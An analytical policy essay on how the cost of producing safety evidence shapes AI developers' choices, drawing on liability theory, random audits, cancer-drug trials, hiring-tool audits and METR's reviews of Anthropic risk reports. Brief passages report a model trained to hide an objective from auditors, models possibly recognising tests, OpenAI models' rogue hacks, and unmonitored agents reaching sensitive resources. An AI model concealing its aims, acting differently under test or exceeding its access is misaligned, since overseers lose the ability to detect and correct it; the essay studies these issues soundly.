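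According to Ding, laboratories can make each warning less likely to speed up a rival by sharing it confidentially with a smaller audience. In a version of the model where laboratories warn others only to make a shared accident less likely, voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk of an accident even though they encourage rivals.

### Penalties that follow the harm

If a developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would benefit from reducing that harm even if it couldn't prove in advance that its practices worked, so it would have a reason to rank practices by *r/c*. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that such liability leads to the right amount of care only if victims are certain to sue and the company has enough assets to pay.

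When either condition fails, a company acts as if the harm were smaller. Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion of harm, and the developer has $20 billion and a 50% chance of being sued. The developer expects to pay $10 billion if the accident happens, so it takes only as much care as would be right for an accident a tenth as bad.

Whether an AI developer could pay damages depends on the company and the accident. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay $20 billion but that many AI start-ups probably couldn't. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, used finances from mid-2025, which are now badly out of date for the largest start-ups. Trout valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, less than the value of the shares it sold in November 2026. Trout also doubted that inability to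 pay was the main problem and put more weight on the race for market share.

Getting to court may be the harder condition to meet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI harms can be hard to trace to specific design choices, and that model developers, product makers and users share the responsibility. Burnat and Davidson add that under the EU's revised product liability law, which doesn't require proof of fault, a victim must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. Liability therefore moves some of the evidence cost from the developer to the victim, who usually knows much less about the system.

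Shavell finds that regulation and liability together usually work better than either alone. Regulation sets a minimum, and liability gives companies that could do unusually great harm a reason to do more, so the minimum can be lower than it would be without liability. But if lawsuits are very unlikely or companies can pay for very little of the harm, liability adds nothing and safety depends entirely on the minimum. That may be the more realistic case for an AI catastrophe large enough to bankrupt its developer.

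California's SB 53 mainly penalises developers over the evidence they provide. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish required documents, making false statements or breaking their own safety frameworks, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Changes to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The penalty for breaking a framework partly punishes unsafe behaviour, but a developer can reduce its risk of being penalised by promising less in its framework.

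The law may also not cover a serious incident. Pho (2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the hacking by OpenAI's models (*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The New York and Illinois laws share its focus on transparency, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws also require incident reports, which at least start from something that went wrong. In Burnat and Davidson's model, effective reporting increases mitigation in the same way as independent audits, but a reporting duty with a narrow scope or little follow-up achieves little.

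### Auditors who can look where they choose

A developer gains little by focusing on easily documented practices if an auditor can examine any practice. In the three-practice example, proving all three costs 8. If an auditor instead paid to examine one practice chosen at random, the average cost would be about 2.7, and the developer wouldn't know which one to prepare. Skipping monitoring would save the developer 3 and carry a one-in-three chance of discovery, so the penalty would have to be more than 9 to make this unprofitable.

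*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict the questions. In the paper's model, a worker who dislikes risk and doesn't know which of two tasks will earn the larger reward puts effort into both.

Unpredictable incentive schemes cost more because people who dislike risk want higher pay to accept them. Ederer and colleagues find that a predictable scheme is better if the worker doesn't mind risk much, if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, or if balanced effort isn't very valuable. A large AI company facing a $1 million penalty could easily meet the first condition, because it may not mind the risk much. Random audits can still deter such a company, but only if the expected penalty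 is larger than what it saves by skipping the work.

Auditors can also use visible results to decide where to look. *How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 1999) responds to the argument that rewards must be weak when some tasks are hard to measure. It proposes auditing the less visible work only when performance on the visible work is high. For example, a regulator might examine monitoring only at developers with excellent refusal scores, and reward those that did well on both. A high refusal score would then make good monitoring more valuable to the developer, so it would have less reason to neglect one practice for the other.

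These schemes need auditors with enough access to find what a developer would prefer to hide. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and avoid revealing it, then asked teams to find it. Several teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. An auditor who can ask the model any question but see only its answers could fail in the same way.

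## Whether developers favour what is easy to document

The models in the previous section explain how evidence costs could lead developers to favour practices that are easy to document, but they don't show how often this happens. The effect is hard to measure in AI because outsiders rarely see the safety practices that a developer considered and rejected. Economists studying cancer drugs found a way around a similar problem.

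### Cancer drugs and the length of trials

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, asked whether drug companies neglect treatments that take a long time to prove. To sell a cancer drug in the United States, a company usually has to show that it helps patients live longer. A trial can show this quickly if most patients die within two years, but takes longer if most live for ten. A biotechnology company paid for a three-year trial for prostate cancer that had spread, while the government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial for prostate cancer that hadn't.

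Budish and colleagues matched American survival records with a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Companies and public funders ran far more trials on patients with the least time to live.

| Patients | Share who survive five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has returned | Not measured, but generally low | 17,679 |
| Cancer that has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
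| Cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer that hasn't spread | About 70% | 6,083 |
| People without cancer (prevention) | Not applicable | 523 |

Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. This alone doesn't show that the time it takes to prove a drug works discourages research. Scientists might have fewer promising ideas for treating early cancers, or patients with early cancers might be willing to pay less for a new drug.

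To separate these explanations, Budish and colleagues looked at blood cancers. Doctors can see whether a leukaemia drug is working by counting blood cells, and the FDA accepts such measurements as a surrogate endpoint, meaning a substitute for survival. In their sample, 92% of approved drugs for blood cancers relied on a surrogate, compared with 53% for other cancers. A company can therefore show quickly that a leukaemia drug works, even if the patients live for many years.

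If long waits for proof discourage research, blood cancers should attract extra trials mainly where patients live a long time, because a surrogate endpoint shortens the wait most there. The data fit this prediction. The study's estimates imply about 16% more trials for blood cancers than for other cancers at a five-year survival rate of 10%, but four and a half times as many at a rate of 70%. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, the gap should be large at both rates.

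Budish and colleagues estimate that each extra year between inventing a drug and selling it reduces research investment by 7% to 23%. If companies could have proved drugs for other cancers as quickly as those for blood cancers, Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have lived about 890,000 more years in total.

Some of this effect is reasonable, because patients also benefit from getting a treatment sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore compared private trials with public ones. For each ten-point rise in the survival rate, the number of public trials fell by 8.6% and the number of private trials by about 13%. The private decline is about 50% larger than the public one. (Budish and colleagues report 35% because they divide the difference by the private decline.) Public bodies paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials with a known funder that lasted more than 20 years. All six drugs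 approved to prevent cancer had either a surrogate endpoint or mainly public funding.

This is strong evidence that the time needed for proof changes what companies work on. But nobody assigned surrogates at random, and blood cancers could differ from other cancers in some way that matters more as survival improves. Part of the effect may come from patents, which last 20 years from filing, so every year in trials leaves one less year of protected sales. Budish and colleagues couldn't tell how much came from patents and how much from impatient managers. AI developers depend less on patents, but delay also hurts them because rivals keep releasing better models.

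A drug company must prove that a drug works before selling it, whereas an AI developer can usually adopt a safety practice without such proof. The effect on AI developers could therefore be much weaker. The drug companies' choices show that companies may neglect something more valuable because it takes longer to prove, much as the cheaper 510(k) route attracts makers of medical devices. But the drug companies were choosing among treatments that had to work, so their choices don't show that companies adopt useless practices because the paperwork is easy.

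### Safety work without safety

Rae and Provan make that stronger claim about workplaces in *Safety Work Versus the Safety of Work* (2019). They distinguish safety work, meaning activities done in the name of safety such as risk assessments, meetings and audits, from the prevention of harm. An organisation may keep doing safety work because it reassures managers or satisfies a customer, even if it prevents no accidents. With two colleagues, they use the term "safety clutter" for procedures that contribute nothing to safe operations, such as having a worker fill in two forms about the same hazard.

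Useless safety work can last for years because serious accidents are rare. If a factory has one every 20 years, a manager who introduces a worthless form will probably see no accident for the next five years, and may credit the form. Rae and Provan explain how this safety clutter survives, but their argument is mainly theoretical and they don't measure how much clutter there is.

The best-known example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

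*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case was full of errors and missed a danger that a careful analysis would have found. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The people involved treated the work as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for over 30 years was safe.

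The Nimrod crash is weak evidence that demands for proof crowd out safety. Haddon-Cave also blamed budget cuts, constant reorganisation and poor leadership at the Ministry of Defence. He recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and having people who knew the aircraft write them. An inquiry into a crash also can't show how many other safety cases led engineers to fix a fault in time.

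New York City's law on hiring algorithms offers evidence from many companies at once. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8, which American regulators have long used as a rough warning threshold for discrimination.

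The ratio is cheap to calculate because nobody has to judge which applicants were qualified. That judgement accounted for nearly all the cost of the €17,000 fairness test described earlier. Without it, an auditor can't tell whether a tool rejects qualified applicants from one group or whether the groups differ in experience. The audit also leaves out age and disability, and a poor result doesn't oblige the employer to stop using the tool.

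For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law requires. Nearly all of the published ratios were above 0.8. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered.

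Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with the law or studied it. Their paper, *Auditing Work*, attributes the narrowing of the definition of a covered tool to industry lobbying, and reports that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

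The New York case partly supports the claim that developers favour what is easy to document, because the law itself favoured a test that was easy to run. But most employers in the student survey published nothing, and weak enforcement and a narrow definition explain that better than the cost of an audit does.

### Inspections and systems that reduce harm

Outside checks can make workplaces safer. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some employers in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't.

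| Outcome at inspected workplaces | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | 9.4% lower | 2% to 16% lower |
| Cost of injuries | 26% lower | 8% to 40% lower |

Levine and colleagues found no evidence that inspections reduced employment or sales or put firms out of business. They valued the avoided injuries at about $355,000 per inspection. Because the agency chose workplaces at random, differences between careful and careless employers are unlikely to explain the result. The study is therefore better evidence about outside checks than anything available for AI.

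The inspectors walked around the workplace, and they could issue fines and order employers to fix hazards. The experiment therefore supports checks with access and legal force, but provides little evidence about the value of a written report. Workplace inspectors can also see hazards directly, such as a missing machine guard. Someone examining an AI company can similarly check its monitoring or its control of model weights, but can't directly observe a model's hidden aims.

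The evidence for documented systems is weaker but still mostly positive. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted ISO 9001, a quality management standard that critics often dismiss as paperwork. Injury rates fell slightly at the companies that adopted it, though total injury costs didn't. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) found about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses after workplaces were certified to OHSAS 18001, a worker safety standard. Employers chose whether to adopt either standard, so some of these gains may reflect other changes they made at the same time.

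The same document can also work in one place and fail in another. Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients. In a randomised trial in Norway, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% (Haugen and colleagues, 2015). But after Ontario told its hospitals to use checklists, deaths across 101 hospitals went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance (Urbach and colleagues, 2014). Yet the hospitals had reported using the checklist for almost every operation.

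Ontario's hospitals started with a lower death rate, so they had less room to improve. Some surgical teams may also have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to prompt. A regulator who counted completed checklists couldn't have told which teams had those conversations.

### AI companies' voluntary commitments

For AI, the evidence is mostly descriptive. Burnat and Davidson cite earlier research in which companies' internal accountability practices depended more on what the companies could show outsiders than on what reduced harm. They also cite *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) as showing a pattern that their model of proxy compliance predicts.

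Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the White House, most of them in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure what companies have disclosed. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, and it might have good reason not to, because a detailed description could help thieves. The study shows that companies often fail to provide evidence for their promises, but it can't show that they neglected the promised practices or chose others because those were easier to document.

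Companies also sometimes adopt safety measures that lose them business. In a public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had criticised Anthropic, Amodei listed several, including strong filters against biological misuse, a delay in releasing the Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these measures were expensive but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to adopt several of them. Most are also easy for outsiders to see, so they don't show that Anthropic would spend as much on a practice that earned it no credit.

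Calvin's own list includes something closer to the predicted distortion. Anthropic had unilaterally promised to slow or stop development if it couldn't give enough assurance that the risk was acceptable, but a later version of its safety policy dropped that promise. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework, which Calvin says contains no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Fear of penalties could explain why the company promised less, but Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. Either motive could have produced these documents, and both may have played a part.

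### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Developers can document progress most easily when a safety score rises without any safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this could happen. They gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on its results on ordinary tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge. They then checked whether more capable models did better on each safety benchmark.

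On many safety benchmarks, more capable models scored higher. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the correlation with capability was about 0.8, where 1 means that ranking models by score and by capability gives the same order. Tests of social bias had much weaker correlations. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were generally more dangerous.

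A developer that trained a larger model for commercial reasons could therefore report a higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety. The score may reflect a real benefit, since a model that has learned more facts will repeat fewer false claims, but the developer would have got that benefit without a safety team. The study shows that developers could mislead in this way. It doesn't show how many do, because it didn't measure how developers choose their safety practices.

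Later work shows that better tests are possible. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy by finding out what a model treats as true, then giving it a reason to lie. For example, a tester might ask a model a factual question directly, then ask it to write as a company spokesperson for whom the true answer would be embarrassing. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. This test takes more work than a list of factual questions because people have to write situations that create pressure to lie, and the tester has to question the model twice.

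Weak benchmarks are common even where nobody uses them to show that a model is safe. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models. Regulators don't reward most of these scores, so demands for safety evidence can't explain why the benchmarks are weak. Researchers are still learning how to measure language models, and they often publish before they have solved the problem.

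### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A developer's risk report is the closest thing in AI to the Nimrod's safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight main claims to argue that the risk from misaligned models is low. One is that models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across most situations without Anthropic knowing. Four arguments support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models.

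Anthropic says that two of the four arguments show only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they could fail only for unrelated reasons. If each of the four had an independent 20% chance of missing a dangerous model, all four would miss it less than 0.2% of the time. But if a model good at hiding its aims could defeat all four, that figure could be as high as 20%. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

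In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to its models' limited capabilities, and less to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

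METR's verdicts on Anthropic's other reports vary. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a version from March, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. METR (2026) concluded in its original review of the February report's section on automated research that the report didn't adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The reviews cover different models and questions, so they don't show whether the reports improved. But METR has twice accepted a conclusion of low risk while doubting part of the case for it.

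The October review contains one sign of proxy compliance, the gap between Anthropic's public evidence on monitoring and what reviewers inferred from the fuller version. Other evidence doesn't fit that explanation well. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. Its report also disclosed embarrassing facts that a company wanting only a reassuring document could have left out. *Anthropic Risk Report*, an analysis on Mowshowitz's blog, lists several of them, including a production run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour and an incident in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

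Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the argument was convincing but couldn't inspect the monitoring themselves.

### Whether auditing comes too early

In September 2026, Cotra argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety was premature, because an auditor needs a precise claim to check and an accepted way to check it. According to Cotra, companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra thinks outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence by forming hypotheses about risk and finding creative ways to test them.

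Cotra also wants investigators to publish as much of that evidence as they can. Companies could then copy each other's methods and find out whether they work, outside scientists could form their own views, and everyone could judge whether the investigators did good work. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack explained its methods but didn't include its prompts or code, so readers can't check everything even in a report written with this aim.

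Amodei had made the opposite case earlier that month, in an essay that Gyges quotes. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to start checking whether companies follow their safety practices and commitments, and called this the key step in making any promise to slow AI development verifiable. This argument could also serve as a reply to Cotra, though neither Amodei nor Gyges was responding to Cotra's post, which came later. Many safety commitments concern plain facts about a company, such as whether it monitors every agent it said it would. An auditor can check this without knowing how to measure a model's aims. Outside researchers have already found weaknesses in the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI this way.

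Cotra accepts that checking compliance is valuable, so the disagreement is mainly about what to do first. Auditing is premature for a claim such as "this model won't try to undermine human control", which nobody can reliably test, but not for one such as "we review every request to copy the model's weights". But if auditors check only claims of the second kind, companies may focus on those and treat a clean audit as proof that the model is safe. Auditors could reduce this risk by stating plainly which important claims they couldn't test.

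### Evidence cost and its rivals

The cost of evidence is one explanation for what AI companies document and what they leave out, along with weak science, secrecy and competition. Each explanation predicts a different result if evidence became cheaper.

| Explanation | If evidence became cheaper |
|---|---|
| Evidence cost | Developers would adopt more of the practices that used to be expensive to prove |
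| Weak science | Developers would run more tests, but the tests still wouldn't settle the question |
| Secrecy | Developers would gather more evidence but keep much of it private |
| Competition | Developers would still avoid practices that slow them down |

Weak science is the best explanation for the gaps in evidence about misalignment. METR had extensive access for its October assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. More money would have bought more of the same ambiguous data. Weak science could be described as an extremely high evidence cost, but the two need different remedies, because a subsidy for running tests only helps once suitable tests have been invented.

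Secrecy explains the low scores on weight security at least as well as the cost of evidence does. It also explains Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment, because the redacted information already existed. Cotra says that companies find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information privately with rivals, and that an attempt at a private exchange between laboratories was very hard.

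Competition is harder to separate from evidence cost because it makes delay expensive. Amodei argues that a company that stays at the frontier has far more influence over industry practice, which gives even a safety-minded developer a reason to avoid long tests. But competition also discourages practices that are easy to prove. For example, anyone could check that a company had put no new model on sale for six months, but the company could lose customers to its rivals in that time.

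The direct price of evidence probably has little influence on the largest developers, because even $5 million for staff and outside evaluators is small compared with what they spend on a model. Delay and demands on a few experts' time are more likely to affect their choices, especially for trials with human participants, where good methods exist but are slow. Money matters more to a small downstream developer. A firm selling hiring software might well choose New York's cheap ratio over a €17,000 test if both satisfied its customers.

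Given the cancer study, evidence costs probably distort some choices in AI, but nobody has measured by how much. Researchers could use the study's method to measure this if a regulator began accepting a cheap, reliable test for one safety practice but not for a similar one. They would compare how much developers spent on each practice before and after the change, which would require internal budgets that developers don't currently publish.

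## Whether evidence costs favour established firms

The CEPS study put the one-off cost of a first quality system, including documents and outside audits for one product, at €193,000 to €330,000. That is 10% to 17% of annual revenue for a firm with sales of €2 million, but under 0.02% for one with sales of €2 billion.

This comparison exaggerates the gap because it uses the cost for a company with 100 employees for both firms. A firm with €2 million in revenue might have 20 employees, and one with €2 billion might have 10,000. The adjusted rows below scale half of the cost with the number of employees, which applies the study's method to firms well outside the range of sizes it was meant for.

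| Firm | One-off cost | Share of one year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| €2 million in revenue, unadjusted | €193,000–330,000 | 10–17% |
| €2 million in revenue, 20 employees | €116,000–198,000 | 6–10% |
| €2 billion in revenue, unadjusted | €193,000–330,000 | Under 0.02% |
| €2 billion in revenue, 10,000 employees | €9.7–16.7 million | 0.5–0.8% |

After the adjustment, the small firm's share is about 12 times the large firm's, instead of 1,000 times. That is still a big disadvantage, and it continues after the first year. In the study, an employee and an audit cost €71,400 a year, which is 3.6% of €2 million.

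### When a fixed cost keeps firms out

A firm enters a market if it expects to earn more than it spends, so an evidence cost keeps out only firms whose expected profit before that cost is smaller than the cost. A small firm may therefore still enter, even if it bears a heavier burden than an established firm.

The timing of the expense also matters. Suppose a product costs €170,000 to develop and has a 20% chance of succeeding and earning €1.5 million. The expected profit is €130,000. If the firm must spend €198,000 on evidence before it can sell anything, it expects to lose €68,000 and won't start. If it had to pay only after the product succeeded, the expected evidence cost would be about €40,000, and the product would still be worth developing. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before sale, so firms pay before they know whether anyone will buy.

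Evidence can also help newcomers. A hospital may trust a well-known supplier without a certificate but refuse to buy from a start-up it has never heard of. If a certificate would persuade the hospital to buy, it helps the start-up more than the established supplier. This works only if buyers trust the certificate and the start-up can afford it.

Some compliance costs rise as a company grows, which weakens the advantage of size. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that the bank HSBC spent $750 million to $800 million a year on preventing financial crime, equal to a quarter of its American business's operating budget. They also cite a study by Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang, in which the average American firm spent 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. Trebbi and Zhang found that the share was highest at workplaces with around 500 employees. Very small firms often get exemptions,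 and very large ones can spread their fixed costs, so medium-sized firms may bear the heaviest burden relative to their size.

### Raising rivals' costs

A large firm may welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) sets out the theory. In an earlier example, large mechanised coal companies in the United States allegedly agreed to high wages across the industry. Oliver Williamson argued in 1968 that such wages could drive out smaller mines, which needed more workers for each tonne of coal.

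Suppose a large firm earns €10 million a year and four small rivals earn €250,000 each. A new rule costs every firm €300,000 a year. The small firms would each lose €50,000 a year, so they would close. If the large firm won half of their business, it would gain €500,000 a year and be €200,000 better off after paying to comply. But if the rule cost €200,000, the small firms would stay, and the large firm would be €200,000 worse off.

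The strategy therefore pays only if the rule is expensive enough to drive rivals out or make them raise their prices, and the large firm gains enough business as a result. A large firm that supports regulation may be using this strategy, but it may also want to avoid a worse rule or reassure its customers.

### Data protection law in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since May 2018, restricts how firms use personal data and requires them to be able to show that they comply. Four studies measured different effects on business: *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023), *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), and *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues,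 2024).

| Study | Data | Main result | Further result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Technology vendors used by over 27,000 websites | Vendor use for EU visitors fell 15% within a week | Concentration among vendors rose 17% |
| Janssen and colleagues | 4.1 million apps in Google's store, 2016–2019 | About a third of apps left | The number of new apps fell by half |
| Chen and colleagues | Companies in 61 countries with different exposure to the EU | Profits fell 8% and sales 2% | Profits fell almost twice as much at small technology companies, with little effect on large ones |
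| Demirer and colleagues | EU and American customers of a global cloud provider | EU firms stored 26% less data after two years | The cost of data rose about 20% on average |

Johnson and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a rule can favour large suppliers. The rule they studied made websites share responsibility for what their vendors did with visitors' data. When websites cut back on vendors, they were more likely to keep the biggest ones, and Facebook and Google gained share. By the end of 2018, the rise in concentration had faded except among advertising vendors, which regulators were examining most closely.

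The fall in new apps is probably more worrying than the loss of old ones, many of which had few users. Nobody can reliably predict which new apps will become popular, so some that developers never built might have been very successful. Janssen and colleagues estimate that the regulation eventually reduced the value consumers get from apps by about a third. This figure comes from an economic model, so it is less certain than the counts of apps.

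None of the four studies separates the cost of producing evidence from the other effects of regulation. An advertising company, for example, may have lost business because it could no longer track people without permission, which was the purpose of the law. In that case, it would have lost the business even if proving compliance had been free. Together, the studies are good evidence that a broad regulation can hurt small firms more than large ones, but only weak evidence that the cost of proving compliance was the reason.

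### Audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act comes closer to isolating the cost of evidence. Congress passed it in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires larger public companies to have an outside auditor check their internal controls over financial reporting, such as rules that stop one person from both approving and making a payment.

*Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (GAO, 2006) found that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while companies worth more than $1 billion paid $0.13, about a ninth as much. Small companies already paid proportionally more for audits before the Act, so the Act didn't cause the whole gap. The number of companies leaving the stock market rose from 143 in 2001 to 245 in 2004, but they also had other reasons to leave.

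A 2025 GAO report gives a better estimate of what the extra audit costs. When companies lost their exemption from the audit of internal controls, their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in that year. An increase of $219,000 is about 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $100 million. GAO concluded that larger companies spend more on complying with the Act but that the burden is heavier for smaller ones. The fees don't include the time of a company's own staff, which can cost more than the auditor.

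Exempting small companies has drawbacks. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that some companies stayed below the $75 million threshold by investing less and paying more cash to shareholders. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that exempt companies generally had to correct their published accounts more often than companies that had the audit. Small companies may make more mistakes anyway, but the comparison suggests that exempting them can also mean losing some useful evidence.

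### The first maker of a new kind of device

Being first can also raise the cost of evidence. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern found that review took about 34%, or 7.2 months, longer for the first high-risk device of its kind. Stern estimated the cost of this delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was. Reviews became much shorter once the FDA had published guidelines on what evidence it wanted, which suggests that pioneers waited longer partly because the regulator was still working out its requirements. Later applicants benefited from that work without the same wait. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, perhaps because they couldn't afford the delay.

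The first AI developer to build a model with a new and dangerous capability is usually one of the largest. A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would therefore often pay to work out how to test that capability, and later developers could reuse some of the tests. Stern's effect could easily work against established firms at the frontier. It is more likely to hurt newcomers downstream, where a start-up may be the first to use AI for a new medical or legal task.

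### Competition at the frontier

At the prices estimated earlier, evidence costs too little to determine which of today's leading developers wins. If every developer had to wait six weeks for a test, their order wouldn't change, although a company about to take the lead would take it six weeks later.

The cost of evidence also does little to keep new companies from reaching the frontier, because they already need so much money for chips and researchers. Delay is a bigger threat to them than fees. During a two-month delay, a new company that spends $1 billion a year spends about $167 million, which is about 33 times the earlier estimate of $5 million for staff and a year of outside evaluation. An established developer has expenses during a delay too, but it can keep selling its older models, while a new company may have nothing else to sell.

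The shortage of qualified auditors could be a bigger barrier than their fees, because it hurts the newest firms even if they have plenty of money. Companies that signed agreements with experienced evaluators this autumn work with people who know their systems, while a new developer would have to compete for whoever was left or pay to train an inexperienced auditor.

### Competition downstream

Evidence costs are most likely to favour established firms in downstream markets. A large maker of hiring software can spread the cost of one quality system over many products and customers, which a start-up selling a single product can't do. Some established firms also avoid much of the cost because they already have a quality system.

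Customers may add to the effect. An employer worried about its own legal duties could choose the supplier with the most impressive documents, as the websites did after 2018. A small supplier might then lose the sale even if its product was fairer. Medical device makers have already withdrawn products that sold too little to justify a new certificate.

Cheap access to powerful models, by contrast, helps smaller firms. Chilson (2025) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that generative AI should help smaller teams compete with larger companies, and that government intervention would limit this benefit if it made AI tools less available. A ten-person firm that once needed its own researchers can now rent a model for a few dollars per million tokens. The saving could be much larger than the cost of compliance, but established firms can rent the same models, so they would still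 have an advantage in producing evidence.

Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that small firms can often meet tax obligations without the new compliance team that AI-specific rules may require. A tax on sales or electricity use also grows with the size of the business, unlike most of the cost of a quality system. But such a tax produces little evidence about safety, so it can't replace testing.

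### Exemptions and the FRONTIER Act

Lawmakers can protect small firms by exempting them from evidence requirements. For hiring tools, a firm's size is a reasonable guide to risk, because a tool with ten customers affects fewer applicants than one with 10,000. Size is a worse guide for frontier models, since a small company's model could be as dangerous as a large company's. Lawmakers writing an exemption for frontier models therefore have to consider what the model can do as well as how much money the company has.

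The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House in July, tries to do this with three tiers. Developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports; reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
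| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | A public safety framework; a yearly outside audit of whether the company follows it; registration and a fee |
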